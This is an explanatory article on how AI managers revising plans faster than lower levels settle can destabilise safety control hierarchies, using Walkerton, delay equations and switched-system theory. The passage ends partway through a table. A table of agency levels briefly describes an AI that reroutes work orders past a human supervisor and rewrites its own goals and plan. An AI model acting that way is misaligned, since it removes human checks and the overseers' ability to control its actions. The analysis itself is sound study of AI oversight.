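# Loss of time-scale separation between levels of a safety control hierarchy

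## What Rasmussen and Leveson say about levels and speed

A safety control hierarchy consists of the levels of people, organisations and machines that keep a hazardous process within safe limits, with each level constraining the one below. Legislators pass laws, regulators write rules under them, company managers turn the rules into policies and plans, and operators follow those plans in a chemical plant or on the bridge of a ferry. Information travels back up through instrument readings and work logs near the bottom, incident reports further up, and accident inquiries and public opinion at the top. Decisions usually change more slowly at higher levels. A parliament may leave a law alone for decades, while an operator adjusts a valve several times an hour. Time-scale separation means that an upper level changes its decisions much more slowly than the level below responds to them.

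AI systems in managerial roles could remove the time-scale separation between levels. An AI manager is an AI system that sets plans, policies or allocations for other controllers, human or automated. It does not have to wait for a quarterly meeting, and could in principle revise a plan as fast as the work beneath it proceeds. Whether this causes failures depends on what function the slowness of the upper levels served, which the two best-known models of the hierarchy only partly explain.

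The older model comes from Jens Rasmussen, who spent decades on industrial risk at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark. His group first studied control systems for hazardous process plants. Accident records then led them to study operators' errors, and later the planners, managers and lawmakers who set the conditions operators work in. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) argued that separate disciplines studying each level separately could not explain how the whole behaves, and that safety researchers should treat risk management as a control problem spanning all the levels. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, built on his work. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) set out the accident model STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), in which accidents come from inadequate control of behaviour and not only from failed parts.

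### A town's water supply as a control hierarchy

One of Leveson's worked examples is the contamination of drinking water in Walkerton, a small town in Ontario. In May 2000, heavy rain carried *E. coli* bacteria from farm manure into Well 5, a shallow well in porous rock, and people who drank the water fell ill and died. No pump or pipe broke, but in STAMP terms, a series of controllers failed to enforce the constraint that the water must stay free of dangerous contamination.

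The controllers sat at several levels. The federal government issued guidelines. The province passed laws and set budgets, and its Ministry of the Environment approved and inspected wells. Elected commissioners set policy for the town's utilities commission, whose manager and foreman ran the wells, added chlorine and measured how much chlorine remained in the water. A controller is any person, organisation or machine that acts on a process to keep it near a goal. Leveson says each controller needs a goal, a way to act, a way to observe the result, and a model of the thing it controls.

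Feedback is the information a controller receives about the process. At Walkerton the foreman's feedback was the chlorine residual, the chlorine left in the water after treatment. A process model is the controller's understanding of the state and behaviour of what it controls, and at Walkerton most of these models were wrong. The operators thought the untreated water was safe and often drank it at the wells. Local health officials stopped receiving adverse test results after the province privatised its laboratories in 1996, and they took the absence of such results to mean that there were no problems.

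Feedback takes time to arrive. A chlorine reading is faster but less accurate than a laboratory analysis of a water sample, and Leveson sees a use for both. She divides the lag in a control loop into the dead time before an actuator responds, the slowness of the process itself, and the interval between sensor readings, and calls only the last "feedback delay". A wider sense of the term is more useful for comparing levels: the whole time before the effect of a decision appears in the reports the decision-maker receives. The foreman's feedback delay could be minutes. The ministry inspected Walkerton in 1991, 1995 and 1998, so its feedback delay was years for anything it could learn only from an inspection.

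A controller's gain is the share of a reported gap that it tries to correct in one revision. Suppose the residual is 0.3 milligrams per litre and the required minimum is 0.5, as it was in Ontario. A foreman who raises the dose enough to close the whole gap of 0.2 works at a gain of 1, and one who closes half of it and then measures again works at a gain of one half. A level's settling time is the time it needs to reach steady behaviour after its instructions change. For the pipes, that might be the hours until the residual stops moving after a new dose. For a utility's staff, it might be the weeks before a new sampling routine becomes habit. If a foreman corrects the full gap again before his last correction has shown up in his readings, he will overdose the water. This is the simplest case of a problem that control theorists treat mathematically.

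Plans and policies need their own measures of time. The revision interval is the time between successive changes to a plan or policy, and the dwell time is how long a policy stays in force before somebody replaces it.

### Slow levels as a source of accidents

Rasmussen discusses speed only briefly. He observes that technology at the operating level of transport, shipping, manufacturing and the process industries changes much faster than management structures do, and that legislation and regulation take even longer to respond. He says that these differing lags "present a problem", and asks researchers to study how the levels interact during a period of change. He repeats the warning about lags when he discusses how objectives pass down the hierarchy.

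Rasmussen's one figure is that regulators typically need 6 to 10 years to develop an adequate prescriptive rule, meaning one that tells a company in detail what to do. By then, the industry may already have replaced the equipment the rule describes. He reports that the fast pace of technology led the United States to rely on a "general duty clause". This clause requires every employer to keep the workplace free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious harm, but lets the employer decide how.

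Rasmussen's second case is production planning, on a scale of months. In classic central planning, managers forecast from last year's results, follow the plan for the year, and revise the planning model only when the period is over. This worked while markets were stable, but it can handle a disturbance only if the planners predicted it. Rasmussen classes it as open-loop control, in which the controller does not use feedback to make corrections during the work. He contrasts it with just-in-time production, a closed-loop method in which output continuously follows customer demand. The long interval between revisions is plainly the problem in this case, and shortening it is the solution.

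Leveson, too, writes that standards can take years to develop or change and may fall behind current technology and practice. She also borrows the term "asynchronous evolution" from the French psychologist Jacques Leplat for cases where one part of a system changes without the necessary changes in other parts. Her example is from 1994, when US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq. The fighters carried new jam-resistant radios that could not reach the helicopters' older sets. Commanders had told the pilots to switch to an older mode for certain types of aircraft, but the list they issued left out the Black Hawk.

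Leveson says a common remedy for delay is to delegate the decision to a lower level that gets its information sooner. Where technology changes quickly, lower levels may have to add to the controls passed down to them or adapt them. This advice makes sense only if the upper level is slower than the lower one.

Walkerton fits the pattern closely. The ministry approved Well 5 in 1979 without special operating conditions. By 1992 it was attaching model conditions to new approvals, and in 1994 the province amended its guidelines to require continuous monitoring of chlorine and turbidity (cloudiness) at wells exposed to surface water, including Well 5. But nobody set up a programme to review existing wells, and inspectors had no instruction to check for the new requirement, which had still not been applied to Well 5 when the outbreak occurred six years later. The official inquiry's *Summary of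 the Report* concludes that continuous monitors at Well 5 would have prevented the outbreak, and traces their absence to shortcomings in the ministry's approvals and inspections.

When Rasmussen and Leveson discuss lag, they treat it as a hazard, and they never say in those passages that a slow upper level protects anyone. Rasmussen does worry about speed in one place. He notes that information technology couples systems so tightly that a single decision can spread quickly through society, as computerised trading showed on Wall Street in 1987. He is concerned there with how far and how fast the effects of one decision travel, not with how often the decision-maker changes course.

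### Simon's case for slow exchange between parts

A reason to value slowness comes from another tradition, Herbert Simon's study of organisations and human problem-solving. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) asked why so many complex systems consist of parts within parts, and how that arrangement affects their behaviour over time. He called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its subsystems are weak but not negligible compared with those inside them. Over a short period, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others. Over a long period, each depends on the others only in aggregate, so the details of what happens inside them do not matter.

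Simon's illustration is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Walls that insulate well separate the rooms, and partitions that insulate poorly divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, then after several hours the temperatures within each room are nearly equal, though the rooms still differ. After several days the whole building is close to uniform. Simon writes r_ij for the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j per degree of difference between them. r_ij is large for neighbours in the same room, small for neighbours on either side of a room wall, and zero for cubicles with no wall in common. If the cubicles are listed room by room, the large values fall into square blocks along the diagonal of the matrix, and no value outside the blocks is bigger than some small number ε.

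The two speeds arise even in the smallest possible building, which has two rooms of two identical cubicles each. The heat-transfer coefficient is r across the partition within each room and ε between each cubicle and its one neighbour in the other room, with units chosen so that each cubicle's temperature rises at the rate at which heat flows in. Differences within a room then die away at least as fast as e^(−2rt), while the difference between the two rooms' averages dies away as e^(−2εt). If r is a hundred times ε, the between-room difference takes a hundred times as long to fade. If ε is raised until it equals r, there is no longer a slow process, and knowing which cubicles share a room no longer helps an observer predict how the temperatures change.

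Simon was interested in how this makes a system easier to understand. Once the temperature within each room has settled, one thermometer per room is enough to follow the building. Applied to a company, this would mean that a director can manage several departments from one summary figure for each, provided each department settles faster than the departments affect one another.

Simon cautiously extended the idea from buildings to organisations, writing that it is "probably true" that in social systems, too, the fast dynamics belong to the subsystems and the slow dynamics to the larger whole. He added that executives are generally believed to plan further ahead the higher their position, but gave no measurements to support either claim. He also uses "hierarchy" more broadly than Rasmussen or Leveson, to mean parts within parts, whether or not anyone is in charge. The heated building is a hierarchy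 in this sense, although nobody at the top controls the rooms.

The idea can still be applied to a chain of command, though this is an inference that Simon did not make. A manager who moves staff or budget between departments makes each department depend on the state of the others. If the allocation changes once a year, the departments are nearly independent between changes, and each can be run and understood from its own records. An AI manager that reallocated every minute would raise ε. To find out why two fitters had left a job half done, a maintenance supervisor would have to look at the state of every other department at that moment.

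### Speed and abstraction

Instructions differ between levels in generality as well as pace. Rasmussen describes objectives at the higher levels as stated in rather general terms. As they pass down, freedom of action multiplies, because there are several ways to carry out each objective and each level has to interpret it for local conditions. Similarly, in Leveson's account, the chief executive of an oil company needs a broader but much less detailed process model than the manager of a single refinery.

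Rules that are revised less often seem to be more general. A rule that has to last a year must cover conditions its author cannot foresee, so the author states it generally and leaves the particulars to whoever is on the spot. If the author will rewrite the rule in a minute, it only has to cover that minute and can specify a valve and its setting, which makes it in effect an order. This is an inference from the two accounts, since neither Rasmussen nor Leveson ties the generality of upper levels to how often they revise. The general duty clause comes closest to evidence for it, because the law relied on a general rule when regulators could not write detailed ones as fast as technology changed.

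A rule can last a long time and still be specific. Ontario's minimum of 0.5 milligrams of chlorine per litre is as specific as an order, yet it can stand for years because the chemistry of disinfection stays the same. Rasmussen similarly says that detailed rules handed down from the top may work well in a stable society. A rule has to be general only if it must go a long time without revision while conditions change. Frequent revision doesn't force a rule to be specific either. An AI manager could review a policy every minute and still keep it general, if its designers or its instructions required it to.

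If orders from higher levels did become specific, the work would be divided differently. Rasmussen favours general objectives partly because they leave detailed rule-making to people who know the context, so delay is only one reason for delegating. An AI manager with instant reports might overcome the delay and still not know that a particular gauge sticks in cold weather. To issue safe orders about single valves, it would need the refinery manager's or the operator's process model, kept up to date for every unit it directs. Leveson warns that accidents often follow when a controller's model does not match the process, and this would then apply to the AI manager's model of each valve.

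Rasmussen reports public concern that general rules are too loose and hard to enforce because they leave so much to companies. Governments responded by requiring firms to document how they implement a general rule and to disclose the documents to the regulator, local officials and the people at risk. Outsiders can read such a document because the policy it describes stays the same for a while. A log of orders that changed every minute would be more complete but much harder to judge.

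### Three claims about slow upper levels

The observation that upper levels are slow does not show that they should be. Three claims are involved, and each needs its own evidence.

The descriptive claim is that upper levels change their decisions more slowly. Rasmussen and Leveson both support it, and Simon thinks it likely. But most of what they report is lag in responding to new technology, which is not quite the same as the interval between revisions. A regulator might take eight years to write a rule on a new process and still issue amended guidance every month. Leveson also notes that physical devices usually change more slowly than the people and organisations that control them, so the order of speeds depends on what one is timing. For example, a plant's managers might reorganise twice in the years it takes a pump to wear out. The claim is safest as a description of decisions in human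 institutions, and it gives no reason why an AI manager should be slow.

Rasmussen, Leveson and Simon do not make the stronger claim that upper levels must be slower to keep the hierarchy stable. On that view, if they are not slower, corrections overshoot or the lower level never settles before its instructions change again. Leveson says that time lags limit how quickly and how far a controller can reduce a disturbance, and that accidents can result when designers fail to allow for them. This means that the controller must suit the delay, but it implies no fixed order of speeds. Rasmussen holds that the stability of a safety control structure can be studied only for a particular system or type of system. Simon's building even counts against the stronger claim. When ε rises to equal r, the temperatures still come to rest, and sooner than before, but one thermometer per room is no longer enough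 to follow them. Heat flow is an easier case, however, because it has no controller using out-of-date reports to pursue a target. Whether a hierarchy of controllers behaves as well depends on its gains, feedback delays and settling times.

The remaining claim is that a slow upper level leaves time for a deliberative check, in which someone other than the author of a proposed change examines it before it takes effect. Leveson makes a related point about product development. She says that early in the twentieth century a basic discovery took about thirty years to become a commercial product, but by 2011 it took two or three, and engineers had lost the luxury of testing designs carefully before use. That passage concerns the technology at the bottom of the hierarchy, not the decisions at the top. For those decisions, she asks for formal evaluation of how each one affects the objectives passed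 down, but she doesn't say how long the evaluation should take.

Walkerton suggests that delay alone does not ensure that decisions are checked. The provincial government was slow to apply its monitoring requirement to old wells, but it moved quickly in 1996 when it closed the public water-testing laboratories. It left in place only a guideline asking laboratories to report bad results to the authorities. The Ministry of the Environment lost 900 of its 2,400 monitoring, testing, inspection and enforcement staff. The inquiry found no evidence that those responsible had properly assessed the specific risks. In 1997 the Ministry of Health asked for a law to make reporting compulsory, and the environment minister declined. In January 2000 the environment ministry's own water policy staff warned in a report that there was no longer any guarantee that officials would learn of contaminated samples.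 The government ignored the report, and the town's water was contaminated four months later.

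## Control theory: correcting faster than feedback arrives

If the Walkerton foreman raises the dose again too early, he will overdose the water. When the excess shows in his readings, he will cut the dose, probably more than once, and the residual will fall too low. An AI manager that revises a plan every hour from day-old reports can repeat a correction two dozen times before the effect of the first one appears in those reports.

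### Day-old reports, revised daily or hourly

Imagine a company with several chemical plants, whose AI manager decides how many technicians work on safety inspections. Inspections have been 100 technicians short for some days. The manager's reports are 24 hours old. At each revision it moves technicians in proportion to the shortage in the latest report, and they start their new work at once. Let x(n) be the shortage at the nth revision, g the gain, and D the feedback delay counted in revisions. Then

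x(n+1) = x(n) − g·x(n−D).

A negative x is a surplus of inspectors, whom the manager has taken from other work such as repairs.

If the manager revises once a day, D is 1. With a gain of one half, the shortage falls from 100 to 50 after the first revision and to zero after the second. But the next report still shows 50, so the manager moves another 25 technicians to inspections, which no longer need them. The surplus lasts a couple of days and then shrinks, and a shortage of about 6 follows on day seven. Each swing is a quarter the size of the one before, so staffing soon settles.

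If the manager revises every hour, D is 24. With the same gain, it moves 50 technicians at each of the first 25 revisions, because the reports still show the original shortage of 100. The real shortage is gone after two hours. By hour 26 there is a surplus of 1,175. Once the manager sees the surplus, it overcorrects in the other direction, and by hour 50 the shortage is 5,725 and growing. No company has that many technicians to move, so a real manager would swing between putting everyone on inspections and putting no one on them.

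The hourly manager can avoid this by correcting less each time. With a gain of 0.5/24, or about 0.02, it moves roughly two technicians in the first hour and closes about half the gap in the first day. It overshoots by about 5 technicians on the fourth day, which is less than the daily manager's overshoot even though the hourly manager revises 24 times as often.

The gap shrinks to zero from any starting point only if g lies between 0 and 2cos(πD/(2D+1)). Matsunaga (1999), in *The asymptotic stability of $x_{n+1}-x_{n}+Ax_{n-k}=0$*, states this condition and credits it to Levin and May (1976), in *A note on difference-delay equations*, and to later work by S. A. Kuruklis. With reports 24 hours old, it gives these limits:

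| Revision interval | D | Limit on the gain | Limit on the gain × D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 12 hours | 2 | 0.62 | 1.24 |
| 6 hours | 4 | 0.35 | 1.39 |
| 1 hour | 24 | 0.064 | 1.54 |
| 1 minute | 1,440 | 0.0011 | 1.57 |

The last column is the total correction the manager makes in one feedback delay, as a multiple of the reported gap. The stability limit on this total rises slightly as revisions become more frequent. The hourly manager with a gain of one half tried to correct 12 times the gap per delay, about eight times the limit. The instability therefore comes from correcting too much per feedback delay, and frequent revisions are dangerous only if the manager doesn't lower the gain to compensate.

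A manager that corrects continuously can close the gap only if the correction rate multiplied by the delay is below π/2, or about 1.57, according to *Stability conditions for scalar delay differential equations with a nondelay term* (2016). *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay* (Haskovec, 2020) describes the behaviour in units where the correction rate is 1. Up to a delay of 1/e, about 0.37, the gap closes smoothly. Between 1/e and π/2 it swings past zero repeatedly, but the swings die out. Beyond π/2 the swings grow without bound. A manager that corrects half the gap per delay is in the middle range, which is why even the stable hourly manager overshot slightly.

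An AI manager may have a gain that nobody chose. If its instructions are to eliminate the shortage, it might order the whole missing number each time, which is a gain of 1. That is exactly at the limit for daily revision and about 16 times the limit for hourly revision. A human manager who did the same would cause the same swings, but hourly revision takes a human a lot of work, and an AI could do it easily.

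### Why the correction comes at the wrong moment

At the limit, the swings in the gap neither shrink nor grow. With daily revision and a gain of 1, the shortage starts at 100, falls to 0, stays at −100 for two days, returns to 0, then stays at 100 for two days, repeating every six days. Matsunaga's proof gives the frequency of this steady swing for any delay, which means a full swing takes 4D + 2 revisions. For the hourly manager that is 98 hours, about four times the age of its reports.

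The report is therefore about a quarter of a swing old. When the true shortage passes through zero, the report shows it at its peak, so the manager moves the most people when it should move none. If staffing swings with a period of about four feedback delays, an auditor has some reason to suspect that the manager is close to its limit.

Managers usually have several gaps to close, and correcting one can affect another. Matsunaga's own theorem covers two gaps where one correction helps close the other gap and the other correction widens it. For instance, adding inspectors might prevent breakdowns and so relieve a shortage of repairers, while adding repairers might take people away from inspections. The limit on the gain g becomes 2cos((πD + |θ|)/(2D+1)), where the angle θ measures the strength of these side effects. At θ = 30 degrees, each side effect is a bit over half as strong as the intended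 effect, and the limit falls by about a third, to 0.68 for the daily manager and 0.043 for the hourly one. A gain that is safe for each gap separately may therefore be too high for both together.

The same equation appears in fisheries. *Optimality and Sustainability of Delayed Impulsive Harvesting* (Lawson and Braverman, 2022) models a population that grows between harvests. Because the managers' data are k harvests old, they remove a fixed share of the population size from that time. The best steady yield doesn't depend on k, but when k is two or more, it can affect whether the population stays near the level that gives this yield.

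Their formulas show why. Near the best yield, a small deviation in the population follows x(n+1) = x(n) − E·x(n−k), which is the technician equation with the harvested share E as the gain. For k = 2, the deviation dies out only if E is below 0.62. The share that gives the best yield is above this limit for any species that could multiply about sevenfold or more between harvests when its numbers are low.

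Lawson and Braverman also found that the population can die out in finite time. A manager who takes 60 per cent of the current stock always leaves 40 per cent, but 60 per cent of an earlier, larger stock may be more than all the fish that remain. These results are mathematical and were checked with simulations, not against fishery records. For a hazardous plant, the lesson is that an allocation rule can look cautious and still exhaust a resource if it uses old figures.

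### How slow an upper level has to be

So far the technicians have obeyed instantly and only the reports have been late. Usually the level below also needs time to carry out an instruction. Control theorists often handle this with singular perturbation, a method for analysing systems with a fast part and a slow part. They first hold the instruction fixed and check that the fast part settles. Then they treat the fast part as always settled and check that the slow part reaches its goal. If the slow part is slow enough, both conclusions hold for the whole system. This resembles Simon's argument that one thermometer per room is enough, except that here the slow part is a controller pursuing a goal.

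Hauswirth, Bolognani and colleagues (2019), in *Timescale Separation in Autonomous Optimization*, worked out how slow is slow enough for a controller that optimises a physical system such as a power grid. In their equations x stands for the state of the system, for example its voltages, and u for the controller's instructions. If u stays fixed, the system settles at a state h(u). A function Φ(x,u) gives the cost of running the system. The controller changes u continuously in the direction that lowers the cost:

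rate of change of u = −ε·H(u)ᵀ∇Φ(x,u).

∇Φ is the slope of the cost. H(u)ᵀ turns that slope into a change of instructions, allowing for how the settled state moves when u changes. The number ε sets how fast the controller runs. The controller uses the measured state x, which may not have settled, in place of the settled state h(u), and this is where instability can come in. Hauswirth and colleagues prove that the combined system converges whenever

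ε < γ/(ζL).

The three constants on the right describe the system and the cost function. To define them, the proof uses a function W that is zero when the system has settled and grows with the square of d, the system's distance from the settled state.

- γ measures how fast the system settles. With u fixed, W falls at a rate of at least γd².
- ζ measures how much new instructions unsettle the system. A small change in u changes W by at most ζd per unit of change.
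- L measures how strongly the controller reacts to an unsettled reading. If x is off by one unit, the direction in which the controller moves u changes by at most L.

The controller can run faster if the system settles quickly, but it must run slower if its instructions are disruptive or if it is sensitive to readings taken while the system is still changing.

For example, suppose a crew has one task. Its output x approaches the instructed level u at a rate a·(u − x), and the manager changes u at ε·c times the gap between x and its target. If W = (x − u)²/2, the constants are γ = a, ζ = 1 and L = c. The condition becomes εc < a, so the manager must correct more slowly than the crew settles.

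The bound is stricter than necessary here. Solving the two equations directly shows that the gap shrinks to zero at every speed, although it overshoots once εc exceeds a/4. The manager's readings are current and the crew starts to respond immediately, so the manager can see early on that its correction is beginning to work, which the technicians' manager could not.

The system is guaranteed to converge below the bound, but it may also converge above it. Hauswirth and colleagues tested two randomly generated systems, each with 20 state variables and 5 inputs. One became unstable above about 10 times the bound, and the other only above about 290 times. The second still converged at 200 times the bound, but much more slowly than it would have if the physical system had settled instantly. A designer who exceeds the bound therefore can't tell from it how close the system is to instability.

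A controller can also settle in the wrong place. *Optimization Algorithms as Robust Feedback Controllers*, a later survey by Hauswirth, Bolognani and colleagues (2021), gives an example with two equally good targets, at 1 and −1, and a system that tends to oscillate before it settles. From the same starting point, the controller reaches one target, reaches the other or diverges, depending only on ε. Near either target, the stability limit works out to ε = 0.25. So engineers who speed up an AI manager and check only that the plant still settles could miss a switch to a different plan. The switch matters if one plan is safer for reasons that the cost function leaves out.

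### Subtracting the corrections still on their way

The technicians' manager could have avoided this mistake because it knew what it had ordered. At each revision, it could have taken the shortage in the day-old report and subtracted the technicians it had moved since then. If every order has exactly the expected effect, the result is the true current shortage. The shortage then follows x(n+1) = (1 − g)·x(n), which is stable for any gain g between 0 and 2, however old the reports are. With hourly revisions and a gain of one half, the shortage falls from 100 to 50, 25 and 12.5 in the first three hours.

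This is the most practical way to handle the delay, and an AI manager is well suited to it because it can keep a perfect log of its orders. The log records only the orders, however, so the method relies on a process model to estimate their effects.

Suppose each order moves b times as many people as the manager expects, perhaps because supervisors send extra staff to be safe. The equation is then x(n+1) = (1 − g)·x(n) − g(b − 1)·x(n−D). The delayed correction returns in proportion to the model's error, b − 1. For gains up to 1, the gap still closes if b is between 0 and 2. At b = 1.5 and hourly revision, the manager overshoots by about 50 technicians on the first day, and each later swing is about half the one before. The manager can therefore be quite wrong about the effect of its orders and still close the gap, as long as some overshoot is tolerable.

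There is less room for error in timing. If the reports are 24 hours old and the manager believes they are 21 hours old, its prediction leaves out three hours of its own orders. With hourly revision and a gain of one half, staffing then swings with a period of about seven and a half hours, and the swings grow by roughly a quarter each day. At the same gain, an error of one hour would do no lasting harm. A manager that relies on prediction therefore has to know how old its information is, and a report with a missing or wrong timestamp can make its control unstable.

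Industry already uses a more ambitious form of prediction called model predictive control, in which the controller uses a model to plan several steps ahead and plans again as new measurements arrive. Hauswirth and colleagues note in their survey that the method gets robustness from feedback but relies on an accurate model every time it plans. Such a model is easier to build for a physical process, such as a distillation column, than for an organization, such as a maintenance department.

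### Stability when both levels run at the same speed

Slow upper levels aren't always necessary, even without prediction. In *A Stability Condition for Online Feedback Optimization without Timescale Separation*, Bianchi and Dörfler (2024) proved that the kind of controller studied in the 2019 paper can be stable at any speed. Their stability condition depends on how strongly the two levels disturb each other instead of requiring the controller to be slow.

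Let V_x measure how far the physical system is from the best state, and V_u how far the controller's instructions are from the best instructions. Bianchi and Dörfler assume that

rate of change of V_x ≤ −μ₁V_x + θ₁V_u

rate of change of V_u ≤ α(−μ₂V_u + θ₂V_x).

α is the controller's speed. The constants μ₁ and μ₂ measure how strongly each level returns to its best position by itself, and θ₁ and θ₂ measure how strongly each level's error disturbs the other. The condition amounts to μ₁μ₂ > θ₁θ₂, which means that self-correction outweighs disturbance across the two levels together. If it holds, one can weight the two errors so that the larger weighted error is always shrinking. α multiplies both terms in the second line, so it affects how fast V_u changes but not whether it shrinks.

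A controller is self-correcting if its instructions would return to a particular value even if the measurements stayed the same, because the cost function penalises instructions far from that value. An AI manager would have this property if it strongly favoured a standard plan and departed from it only for a good reason. Bianchi and Dörfler show that under fairly standard conditions a designer can always satisfy the requirement by adding a large enough penalty to the cost. The penalty lets the controller run fast, but it also moves the optimum, so the system settles in a state slightly worse than the best one.

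In the first simulation, the theorem guarantees stability at every α, whereas the 2019 bound would have allowed α only up to 10.1. A disturbance jumped back and forth between two values. Controllers with small α responded too slowly to keep up, while one with α = 100 quickly found the new optimum after each jump. At larger values the controller still converged, but it overshot and oscillated. In the second simulation, which set upper and lower limits on the instructions, a very fast controller switched abruptly between the two limits, behavior that plant staff following the instructions would be unlikely to consider stable.

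Their theorem also doesn't cover the hourly manager with day-old reports, because their controller uses the system's current output. *Optimal linear stability condition for scalar differential equations with distributed delay* (Bernard and Crauste, 2014) gives a related result for late reports. Suppose something corrects the gap immediately at a rate p, while the manager corrects it from old reports at a rate q. If both rates are positive and p is at least q, the gap closes however old the reports are.

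This gives some mathematical support to Leveson's advice to delegate decisions to a level that gets its information sooner. If supervisors at the plants close 60 per cent of the actual shortage every hour, the hourly manager with a gain of one half no longer causes growing swings. But the manager still keeps pushing staffing away from the target because of old information, and each swing is about five-sixths the size of the last, so the disturbance lasts for many days.

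### When the level below consists of people

The 2019 bound assumes that for every fixed instruction the system has exactly one settled state, and that it approaches this state at some minimum rate from any starting point. A well-designed electrical or chemical process can come close to this, but a workforce may not. The fifth reassignment in a day could take longer than the first, because people have to hand over half-finished jobs each time. They might also stop responding promptly if they expect another change within the hour. γ would then fall as the manager sped up, and a manager that was below the bound when engineers tested it could exceed the bound in use. The theorems use no data about people, so they don't give the size of this effect. They also don't cover switching between policies that are each safe alone, a related problem that needs its own analysis.

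Measuring γ is also difficult in practice. Hauswirth and colleagues suggest estimating it, along with ζ, from how fast the system settles when the controller is disconnected. With a workforce, this would mean leaving a plan unchanged until people had settled into it. A company whose AI manager revised the plan every hour from its first day would never get that measurement.

Reports from people also vary in age. Haskovec analyses a controller that acts on an average of old readings, weighted by age. If the weights fall off exponentially, so that fresh readings count most, overshoot begins at a lower average delay than with a single fixed delay (0.25 compared with 0.37). But with these weights the swings always die out, because part of the information is nearly current. Relying on this in a chemical plant would be risky, because routine figures may arrive promptly and bad news late, so the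 fresh reports could be the ones that matter least for safety.

The equations also omit the disruption caused by each change of instructions. The well-behaved hourly manager moved about two technicians in its first hour and kept making small adjustments for days. Every move would require travel and a handover, and might leave a valve half repaired. This disruption is a reason to prefer the daily manager even though it overshoots more, but stability theory doesn't account for it.

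People can also do better than the models. In the unstable example, a supervisor with hundreds of surplus inspectors and no one left to repair pumps would probably call head office, or refuse to release anyone else, well before the day was over. Bernard and Crauste's condition requires this kind of immediate correction, which the technician equation leaves out. If the company replaced its supervisors with software that carried out every order, the correction would be lost and the plants would behave much more like the equation.

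## Control theory: changing policy before the level below has settled

The technicians' manager kept one policy and only adjusted a number. An AI manager could also replace the whole policy, which can do harm even if every report is current and every policy is safe on its own.

Suppose a chemical plant has 100 overdue repairs and 10 more fall due each day. Under plan A, the plant's own crews repair equipment where it stands. Under plan B, they remove it and send it to a contractor. Either plan takes two days to prepare and then completes 30 repairs a day. If the manager keeps to one plan, the backlog rises to 120 and then falls by 20 a day. But scaffolding for plan A is no use for plan B, so each switch means another two days of preparation. With a manager who switches every two days, no repairs get done and the backlog grows without limit. If the manager switches every three days, the backlog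 grows by 20 over the first two days and falls by 20 on the third. It shrinks only if each plan stays in force for more than three days on average.

Each switch leaves a disturbance, here 20 extra repairs, that takes time to clear. Control theorists model the problem as a switched system, which at any moment follows one of several rules, called modes.

### Switching slowly on average

The standard condition comes from Hespanha and Morse (1999), in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*. They had in mind a supervisor that chooses among several controllers because nobody has a good enough model of the process to settle on one. Let N(s,t) be the number of switches between times s and t. Switching is slow on average if, for every such interval,

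N(s,t) ≤ N₀ + (t − s)/τ_D.

τ_D is the average dwell time. N₀, the chatter bound, allows for occasional bursts. With τ_D at four hours and N₀ at 3, a manager could change policy at most five times in an eight-hour shift, but three of those changes could come within minutes of each other.

Hespanha and Morse prove that if all the modes are linear and settle at some common minimum rate, the switched system also settles when the average dwell time τ_D is long enough, and that a finite τ_D is sufficient. This holds for any burst allowance N₀. A larger burst of switches can make the disturbance bigger at first, but the disturbance still dies out.

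The proof gives each mode its own measure V of how far the system is from rest. While a mode is in force, its V shrinks at a rate of at least γ. The modes need different measures because a state that is nearly at rest under one policy may be far from rest under another, as half-finished scaffolding is under plan B. When the supervisor switches, it also changes measures, and the value can jump by a factor of at most ν. After N switches in a time T, the disturbance is therefore at most ν^N·e^(−γT) times its original value. It shrinks in the long run if

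τ_D > ln ν/γ.

For example, if a switch can at worst double the disturbance, and the disturbance halves every two hours, policies must last more than two hours on average.

An average dwell time is a weaker restriction than a fixed minimum. Della Rossa and Tanwani (2024), in *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, give a counterexample: a system that is stable if every dwell time is at least some value, but not if the dwell times only average that value. Testing a plant under a rule of "at least 30 minutes between changes" therefore doesn't show that an average of 30 minutes is just as safe.

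Some sets of policies need no dwell time. Liberzon, Hespanha and Morse, in *Stability of switched systems*, identify a class of linear systems that stay stable however fast a supervisor switches between modes. In the simplest of these systems, the modes' effects commute, meaning that the order in which they act makes no difference. One measure V then shrinks under every mode, so ν is 1 and ln ν is zero. Two inspection routes might come close to this if the inspectors need no preparation to change routes.

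### Five levels of authority and one margin

In March 2026, Eslami and Yu, two engineers at McGill University, extended this analysis to AI agents in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*. They define agency as the authority to change parts of the control system while it is running. A machine that works unattended under a fixed rule is autonomous but has no agency in this sense. They distinguish five levels, each including the powers of those before it. The examples in the last column are illustrations for a maintenance department.

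| Level | What the AI may change while running | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Assigns technicians by a fixed formula |
| 2 | Its memory and parameters | Gives overdue jobs more weight in the formula |
| 3 | Which strategy or tool it uses, from a set list | Switches from plan A to plan B |
| 4 | How the parts of the process connect | Sends work orders straight to crews instead of through a supervisor |
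| 5 | Its goals and the design of the system | Aims to avoid shutdowns instead of clearing the backlog, and writes a new plan to do so |

Every power above level 1 can unsettle the system, and so can delay at any level. Eslami and Yu prove that the system still settles if

γ > L_θρ + L_dη + βτ̄ + ln ν_σ/τ_σ + ln ν_c/τ_c.

On the left, γ is again the rate at which disturbances die out if nothing changes. The terms on the right are the costs of change:

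- L_θρ is the cost of adaptation. ρ limits how fast the agent changes its parameters, and L_θ is how sensitive the system is to those changes.
- L_dη is the same for continuous changes to goals and designs.
- βτ̄ is the cost of delay, where τ̄ is the largest total delay from sensing, reasoning, calling tools and deciding.
- ln ν_σ/τ_σ is the cost of switching strategies, with ν_σ the worst jump at a switch and τ_σ the average dwell time.
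- ln ν_c/τ_c is the cost of reconnecting the parts of the process.

Eslami and Yu call the inequality a stability budget. They simulate it on a small system with two modes, in which every switch is also a reconnection, so one term covers both. No goals change, so L_dη drops out. They set L_θ to 0.8, β to 2.5 and ν to 2.2, and compare two cases:

| | Stable case | Unstable case |
|---|---|---|
| Natural settling, γ | 0.609 | 0.609 |
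| Adaptation, 0.8 × ρ | 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.120 | 0.8 × 3.5 = 2.800 |
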